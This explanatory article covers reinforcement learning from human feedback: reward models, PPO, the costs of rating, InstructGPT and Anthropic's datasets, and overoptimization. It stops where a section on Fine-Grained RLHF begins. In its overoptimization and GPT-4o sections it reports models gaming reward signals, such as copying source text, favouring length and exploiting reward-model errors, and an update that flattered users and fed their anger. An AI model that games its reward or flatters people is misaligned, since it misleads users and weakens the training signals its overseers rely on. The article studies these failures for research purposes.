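# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for value alignment: fine-grained ratings, reward models and their costs

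## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Raters compare or score a sample of these outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system then trains to produce outputs with high predicted scores. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and began applying it to language models in 2019. It became famous at the end of 2022, when OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. He describes RLHF as the stage that shapes the style of a model's language and instills subtler preferences that are hard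 to quantify.

Developers also use RLHF for value alignment, which means making a model behave in line with human values such as honesty or harmlessness. How well this works depends on what the raters judge and how much of their judgment is captured when it is converted into a number.

### Why text prediction is not enough

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Text reaches it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the first and longest phase of training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until it gives high probability to each token in a huge collection of documents. For a document of $m$ tokens, training minimizes

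$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}),$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th token, $x_{<j}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. Nothing in this sum refers to truth or usefulness. A page of confident errors counts in the same way as a page of facts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, call the objective misaligned for this reason: predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

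Lambert illustrated the difference by giving two models the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that had completed only this first phase, named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by further training the same base model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

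One remedy would be to write a reward function, a rule that gives every action a number so that a learner can adjust its behaviour to collect more. A simple rule for a thermostat gives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Nobody has such a rule for a reply to a person who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert notes that a single number would have to cover helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste.

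Von Neumann and Morgenstern published a theorem in 1947 under which one number can represent a person's preferences, but only if those preferences obey certain axioms. One axiom is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Lambert argues that raters satisfy almost none of the axioms, because their preferences drift while they work, change with the framing of the question and are sometimes circular. Pooling many raters' preferences adds to the problem, because Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one and still meet a few basic standards of fairness.

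RLHF works around these problems without solving them. It relies on people often being able to tell which of two answers is better, even when they could not write the better one themselves. The result is an estimate of what certain people chose under certain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their model as aligned with the stated preferences of their raters and researchers, not with broader human values.

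### From example answers to a reward model

The standard pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them using the same loss as before, applied only to the answer's tokens. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a student who must reply to a professor about a late assignment. The demonstration data contain a polite reply with an apology and a new deadline. The preference data add a rude reply that tells the professor to deal with it, and record that the polite one is better.

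*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives several reasons to collect comparisons as well as demonstrations. Good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, and a fixed set of them does not adapt when the developers' aims change. Qualities such as politeness or creativity also have no single correct answer to imitate. One can add that demonstrations only show the model what to do, whereas a comparison also includes an answer to avoid.

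The fine-tuned model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) puts the number of judgments at thousands to millions for current language models. A reward model then learns from these judgments. It is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number.

The bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

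$$\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the one that lost. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two rewards. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each answer's reward plus random noise and picks the answer with the higher total. If the noise is independent from answer to answer and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell-like curve, the formula gives the exact probability of each choice.

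Training then looks for the reward model under which the recorded choices are most probable. With $N$ comparisons, and with $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters, it minimizes

$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big),$$

where the index $i$ runs over the comparisons.

If two answers have rewards of 3 and 2, the gap is 1. Since $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, the model predicts that raters will prefer the first answer about 73% of the time. If a rater prefers the first answer, the comparison adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the sum. If the rater prefers the second, it adds 1.31. A reward model that gave both answers the same reward would add 0.69 in either case. A less expected choice also produces a larger correction. The gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.27 when the rater prefers the first answer and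 0.73 when the rater prefers the second.

Rewards of 103 and 102 would have given the same 73%. Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a reward model trained this way can rank two answers without indicating whether either is acceptable. Lambert makes the same point about the data, noting that the winning answer is often just the less wrong of the two.

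### The reinforcement learning step

Once the reward model exists, the language model trains against it. In this role the language model is called the policy, since it is a rule for choosing the next token. It should earn high reward without straying too far from where it started, and the usual objective expresses both wishes:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

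The symbol $\pi$ is the policy being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from a collection $\rho$ and answers $y$ that the policy produces. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, equal to $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

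The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It was trained on a limited set of answers, and a policy that moves far from them can produce text that scores well but reads badly, a failure known as overoptimization. A larger $\beta$ guards against this but leads to a smaller gain in reward.

The choice of $\beta$ also affects whose preferences the final model reflects. As Zeng and colleagues set out, the best policy for this objective gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the two earlier answers with a reward gap of 1 are the only possible ones, and the reference policy gives each half the time, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, which matches the split among raters. With $\beta = 0.5$ the figure is 88%. With $\beta = 0.1$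 it is more than 99.99%, so the 27% of judgments that favored the other answer have almost no influence on what users read.

The solution can't be computed directly for real policies because they have far too many possible answers, so the early systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to approach it. Roughly, in each round the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward. PPO then makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its score beat the estimate and less likely if it fell short. It limits each change by clipping, which means that once a token's probability has moved beyond a set ratio of its old value, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the objective. The updated policy then writes the answers for the next round.

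In the standard setup, the reward model scores only the finished answer. A 300-token answer gets one number, a holistic reward, and training with PPO takes many samples to determine which tokens contributed to it. Much of the interest in more detailed judgments comes from this limitation.

### The forms a judgment can take

Suppose that a model writes three sentences about the Eiffel Tower, and the second gives 1899 as the year of its completion instead of 1889. The rest is correct and well written. A rater could respond in any of these ways:

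| Form of judgment | The rater's response | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs down | One bit about one answer, with no reason and no better answer beside it |
| Comparison | The other answer is better | The order of two answers to the same prompt |
| Graded comparison | The other answer is much better | The order and a rough size for the gap |
| Numerical score | 2 out of 5 | A level of quality, comparable across prompts if raters use the scale alike |
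| Marked span | The second sentence is false | The place of the error and its kind |
| Checked criterion | "Gives the correct year": no | The requirement that failed, separate from everything else |

Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps scores as supplementary data. Even when raters grade how strongly they prefer one answer, the grades are usually discarded. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, and then reduced each rating to a winner and a loser. Scores can also be converted into comparisons. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one picked at random. A team that has bought scores can derive comparisons from them, but it can't work out from a comparison alone which sentence in an answer was false.

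The other forms need their own training methods. With scores, the reward model learns to predict the score by ordinary regression, without the Bradley-Terry formula. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be used with Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. Marked spans allow a dense reward, in which parts of the answer receive their own scores, so the wrong date lowers the reward only for the sentence that contains it. Criteria usually come as a weighted checklist, and the reward is the sum of the weighted results.

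Feedback is fine-grained when raters record more than which answer is better. They can mark the spans where something went wrong, and they can show what went wrong by scoring accuracy and tone separately. If those scores apply to the whole answer, the policy's reward is better explained but no denser than before. Raters can also write out their criticism. Lambert describes both written and token-level feedback as a richer signal that is harder to collect and that developers have not used much.

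### What judgments cost

Pay is the most visible expense. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from a strong language model costs less than a cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs about \$500,000 and delivers weekly batches over some six weeks. At one to ten dollars each, that would buy 50,000 to 500,000 judgments, but a good part of the early batches usually goes to waste while the buyer and vendor work out what they want.

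Expert raters are more expensive and take longer to book. Almost anyone can say which of two emails is more polite, but judging a proof takes someone who can follow it. Lambert writes that buyers have to reserve raters for mathematics and programming weeks ahead. Delays matter more for preference data than for most other kinds, because the judgments are most useful when they are about answers from the current model or a closely related one. If a team waits two months for its raters, it may no longer be using the model they evaluate.

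Quality control also takes staff time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants with a test, trained the people they hired, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Even so, these raters agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons. The 73% in the worked example is a different measure, the chance that one rater picks the better answer. Two raters who each follow the Bradley-Terry formula independently at a gap of 1 would agree 61% of the time, since they must both pick the better answer ($0.73^2$) or both pick the worse one ($0.27^2$). If every pair of answers had the same gap, agreement of 72.6% would imply a gap of about 1.6.

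Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness, which more training or a second opinion can reduce, and some from real differences in values. The basic formula treats both as noise around one shared reward. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring the differences can bias the reward model and leave the policy poorly aligned with the people it is meant to serve. Remedies such as a reliability parameter for each rater or a separate reward model for each group need more judgments per person. They also require the developer to decide, on grounds other than statistics, whose reward the policy should maximize.

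Designing the rating task takes more thought than money, but it affects what the labeling budget buys. A five-point scale with a middle lets raters declare a tie, while an eight-point scale forces a choice. The choice of which answers to show also matters, because in the Bradley-Terry model the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. That product is 0.25 for an even match, 0.20 at a score gap of 1 and 0.05 at a score gap of 3. Liu and colleagues describe methods that use such calculations to pick the most informative pairs and the most suitable rater for each. However, close pairs are presumably also the ones that raters judge most slowly and disagree on most, so the plan that needs the fewest comparisons may not take the least time.

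PPO also requires computing and engineering, separate from the raters' work. It has to generate new answers throughout training, and it involves four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. A method can greatly reduce the computing and engineering without reducing the number of human judgments needed.

### Three savings that are easy to confuse

Papers that promise cheaper alignment may mean any of three things. A method can do without a reward model, so that the policy trains on the judgments themselves. It can do without fresh samples, so that nobody has to generate new answers with the model in training. Or it can do without new labels, so that no person judges anything beyond what an existing dataset already contains. One example each is enough to show that none of these brings the others with it:

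- **No reward model:** the Tülu 3 team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs directly, yet it still generated new answers with its own model and had them judged, by a language model in this case.
- **No fresh samples:** a team can pay raters to judge a fixed stock of old answers, fit a reward model to the results and fine-tune the policy on the answers that score highest.
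- **No new labels:** in Constitutional AI, Anthropic let a language model make the comparisons for harmlessness on the basis of written principles, and then trained a reward model and ran reinforcement learning in the usual way.

The terms "offline" and "online" are used inconsistently in RLHF. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLHF offline when the preference dataset is fixed and online when new preferences arrive during training. Others use "online" for any method that samples new answers. PPO with a finished reward model is therefore offline under the first definition, because it collects no new preferences, but online under the second, because it samples new answers.

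That combination is possible only because the reward model takes the rater's place. *RLHF Deciphered* lists reducing the cost of collecting feedback while the policy trains as one of a reward model's two purposes. With a reward model, PPO can use scores for any number of new answers without anyone being paid to read them. A method that drops the reward model but keeps the fresh samples needs another judge for every new answer. If that judge is a person, the method may reduce computing but increase spending on labels.

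## InstructGPT and the comparison of whole answers

OpenAI made InstructGPT by further training GPT-3, its large language model from 2020, on people's rankings of whole answers. It described InstructGPT in March 2022, eight months before releasing ChatGPT, and later work on RLHF is usually compared with it. Most of the method came from three earlier papers, in which many of the problems that critics still raise had already appeared.

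### From video clips to summaries

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human comparisons of short video clips. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one in three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

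The human feedback cost little because people judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and a reward model scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or \$36 at the US minimum wage, compared with \$25 for computing.

They also found that the timing of the judgments mattered. In one test with simulated raters, they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, when the agent still played badly. An agent trained this way on Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. It was maximizing the output of a reward model that had learned only part of what makes good play.

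*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. Raters read four continuations of a text and chose the best. About 5,000 such choices were enough to make the model continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style. Raters preferred these continuations to the original model's in 86% to 88% of cases.

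Summarization took 60,000 choices from raters and went less well. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, but they liked a simple copy of the first three sentences even better. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. They suspected some raters just checked whether a sentence came from the source, a quick way to confirm its accuracy. The raters chose the same summary of a Reddit post as the researchers only 46% of the time. Random guessing would have given 25%, and the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

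Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix the labeling by sending raters comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, giving them regular feedback and tracking agreement throughout. They collected 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries. Raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). Summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback beat the human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples. The better data took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the reinforcement learning for a 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

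### The raters and the three datasets

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues widened the task from summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers typed, such as requests for stories, lists of ideas or rewritten paragraphs. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged text that might upset people, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts and named the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flags and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 on the written replies.

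Selecting raters who agreed with the researchers does not appear to have inflated how often the raters agreed with each other. A second group of raters, who came from the same suppliers but took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. Neither group resembles the public, however. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), then American (17%).

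The three stages of training each had their own set of prompts:

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing |

Raters wrote most of the prompts for the first stage, because early customers rarely phrased their requests as instructions. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the second stage and all of them for the third. During reinforcement learning, the policy generated about 256,000 answers, and the reward model scored each one without a person reading it.

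OpenAI's raters first gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and marked whether it had each of a series of faults, including failure to follow the instruction and harmful advice. They then ranked the answers. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings and used the scores and fault labels for evaluation. It had therefore collected a kind of fine-grained feedback but did not use it to train the policy.

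OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled the training data, but to reverse that order in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explained that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training the model for these would have meant deciding when it should refuse a request, which they left for later.

### How one ranking becomes many pairs

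Suppose that a rater ranks four answers as A, B, C, D, from best to worst. The ranking implies a winner for every pair: A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. That makes six comparisons. In general, $K$ answers give

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so nine answers give 36. The 33,207 rankings must therefore have produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties, which OpenAI dropped.

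Ranking saves reading time. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, or four for each answer read, while comparing answers two at a time produces only one pair for every two answers read. The true saving is smaller than this eightfold difference because putting nine texts in order is harder than choosing between two.

The pairs also hold less information than their number suggests, because once A ranks above B and B above C, A must also rank above C. Six independent yes-or-no judgments could come out in $2^6 = 64$ ways, but the six pairs from four answers can come out in only $4! = 24$ ways, one for each possible order. Nine answers give 36 pairs, which could come out in about 69 billion ways if they were independent, but nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders.

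This caused trouble in training. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each answer turned up in as many as eight different pairs. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. If the reward model gives the four answers scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, three pairs have a gap of 1, two have a gap of 2 and one has a gap of 3. Using the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ from the previous section, the average is

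$$\frac{3(0.313) + 2(0.127) + 0.049}{6} \approx 0.21.$$

Each prompt carries the same weight, whether its ranking produced six pairs or 36. The reward model also processes each answer only once, which saves computation.

The reward model predicted raters' choices about as well as another rater would have. OpenAI tested this by splitting its raters into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy.

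### What the training cost and achieved

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, together took less than 2% of the computing used to train the original GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second. The figures don't include the raters' pay, but OpenAI described the cost of data and computing together as a fraction of what it had spent on GPT-3.

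Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prompt with well-chosen examples of the task, raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

These win rates rely on the same kind of judgment that the model was trained on, so some of the gain could come from learning what the raters liked. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this after their experience with copied summaries. Results on other measures were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no fewer without that request, and it showed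 no improvement on tests of bias. It also tended to hedge when a question had an obvious answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what the model knows.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

A month after the InstructGPT paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a similar project at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at every turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help and chose the better reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

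Anthropic managed its raters more loosely than OpenAI did, mostly letting them decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. It kept raters based on how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and did not check whether they agreed with anyone else. Early in the project, about 20 people produced 80% of the data.

When Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, while chance agreement would be 50%. This figure isn't directly comparable to InstructGPT's 72.6%, which measures agreement among raters. The closest counterpart is the 77% agreement between raters and researchers in the summarization project. The 320 comparisons may also have been unusually hard, since Anthropic's reward model scored several percentage points lower on them than on the full test set.

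| Project | Raters' task | Judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari, 2017 | Pick the better of two clips | 700 to 5,500 per task | Not comparable |
| GPT-2 summaries, 2019 | Pick the best of four | 60,000 | 46% with researchers on Reddit posts (chance: 25%) |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Pick the better of two | 64,832 | 77% with researchers |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rank 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 rankings | 72.6% among raters |
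| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Pick one of two replies | About 162,000 | 63% with researchers |

Noisy labels in this quantity still produced a useful model. About 57% of the time, crowdworkers preferred answers from Anthropic's final assistant to those from professional writers hired for the comparison, although the researchers advised caution about that result.

### What a single score hides

Anthropic's two datasets show how much a single score depends on the mix of judgments behind it. A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one, because the two qualities conflict in many conversations. Training on both datasets worked, especially with larger models, but the reward model still gave only one score. How much added help could offset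 added harm in that score depended on the data. Nobody had written that trade-off down, and the score didn't reveal it.

A comparison also doesn't record why the rater preferred one answer. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, one sentence of an otherwise good answer gave the wrong year. If the other answer had the right year but was badly written, a rater might reasonably choose the one with the error, and the reward model would treat the false sentence as part of a winning answer. With enough varied comparisons, the model could learn that wrong dates are bad, but only if raters notice them. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and found that the workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

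The effects show up in reward models' errors. Anthropic's reward model scored a detailed explanation of American presidential elections that contained subtle errors above a reply that admitted not knowing the answer. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model was biased towards longer summaries. They had people make small edits to improve summaries, and when those edits also shortened the summary, raters preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. Longer summaries often contain more of the original post, so length and quality are correlated in the training data. Comparisons of whole summaries make it hard to tell which one raters were rewarding.

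The data also records little about disagreement between raters. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so a choice that nearly everyone would make looked the same as one that would have split the raters in half. Paying for a second opinion would reveal the difference, and marking the exact location of an error would deal with the problem of the wrong date, but both add to the cost of each answer.

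### When the score rises and the quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated overoptimization with human raters. They trained several policies against the same reward model, optimizing some more strongly than others, and asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but beyond a certain point raters liked them less even as the reward model's predicted score kept rising.

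Measuring the effect precisely would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a model. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

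They increased the pressure on the reward model in two ways. One was PPO, usually with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favorite. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain from reinforcement learning followed

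$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The first term is the benefit of training, and the second is the damage from exploiting the reward model's errors. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$. The formula also implies that the whole gain is gone at $e \cdot d^*$, about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Best-of-$n$ followed a similar curve, $d(a - bd)$, with its own constants. Gao and colleagues settled on that formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

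Random error in the reward model's scores can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. Picking high-scoring answers then raises quality, on average, by half as much as it raises the score, because the other half of the gain is error. Quality still goes up. For it to go down, the relation between score and quality has to change as the policy produces answers unlike those in the training data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length stops helping readers.

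Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policies with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than policies with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The damage also occurs without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that train directly on preference pairs.

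The gold model makes all this measurable, but its scores are correct by definition in these experiments, so the resulting curves leave out a source of error. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can differ from what people want, for instance when a rater picks an answer that only appears to do the job.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

That problem became public after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised almost anything they wrote. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

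In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI named several likely causes that had seemed harmless individually. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the flattery worse in some cases.

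OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop it from releasing a model that flattered users. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead because the evaluation and trial results were good.

With a thumbs-up, the person an answer is about rates the whole answer. The rating can't show whether the answer was useful or made that person feel good. A reward model could predict such ratings perfectly and still train a model to flatter, so this failure was different from the one Gao and colleagues measured. The small trial had a similar weakness because it tested whether users liked the model, which they did.

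### Whether the remedies are enough

Defenders of RLHF reply that overoptimization is manageable. The usual remedies are keeping the policy close to its starting point, collecting new judgments as it changes, and building better reward models.

The KL penalty does the first of these, and nearly all the systems described here used one. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. It kept the policy from drifting as far, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty is useful only when developers know roughly where quality peaks, and finding that out takes more human judgments. Increasing the penalty also never fully restored InstructGPT's performance on reading comprehension tests, which had fallen below GPT-3's. Mixing some of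 GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning worked better.

The evidence for collecting new judgments is better. In the 2019 experiments, raters preferred summaries from a model that received fresh labels during training about 65% of the time over those from a model trained on a fixed set of the same size. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly every week for about five weeks and reported significant improvement, although their crowdworkers probably also improved over that time. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that splitting a policy's total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final score by $b\,d\log k$. Each doubling of the rounds therefore adds about $0.69\,bd$. The estimate assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues had not tested.

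New labels cost money and are hard to check quickly. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes identified a careless rater only after that person's labels had been used to train the reward model. New labels also don't help if they contain the same bias as the old ones. The ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery came from real ChatGPT users, so collecting more of them would have further rewarded flattery.

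The remaining option is to build better reward models, where progress is steady but slow. In the summarization project, doubling the amount of data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8. Bai and colleagues tested robustness by training two reward models on separate halves of their data, then using one to train a policy and the other to check it. Their scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used for training gave increasingly higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

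The most direct recent evidence on how far more data can go comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They asked how much real improvement $M$ comparisons can support when the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point. Their answer is that the gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

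The reasoning treats training as a search for the best of many answers whose true quality follows a bell curve. The best of $m$ random draws from such a curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average, so each additional draw helps less. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers and provide no information about the rest, which caps the gain however the data is used. The divergence limit sets a separate cap, and the lower one applies.

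To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues treated the judgments of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as correct. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

It gives developers a rule for the first remedy, which is to let the allowed divergence $K$ grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by only about 2.3. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only 22%, since $\log M$ grows by half and $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human judgment, the additional labels would cost at least about a million dollars.

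The limit applies to comparisons chosen in advance, without knowing which answers are good. It doesn't constrain repeated collection in the same way, because each round can focus on answers that looked promising in the previous one. The theory also assumes that learning about one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, whereas real reward models do generalize between similar answers. Every label in the theory compares two whole answers, so it doesn't cover how much a developer could gain by asking raters for more detail about each one.

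## Fine-Grained RLHF and the marking of errors in text

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked raters to mark the irrelevant or false parts of a single answer and note what was missing, rather than choose between answers. The researchers trained a reward model for each of these three kinds of error and used all three to train the policy, a method they called Fine-Grained RLHF.

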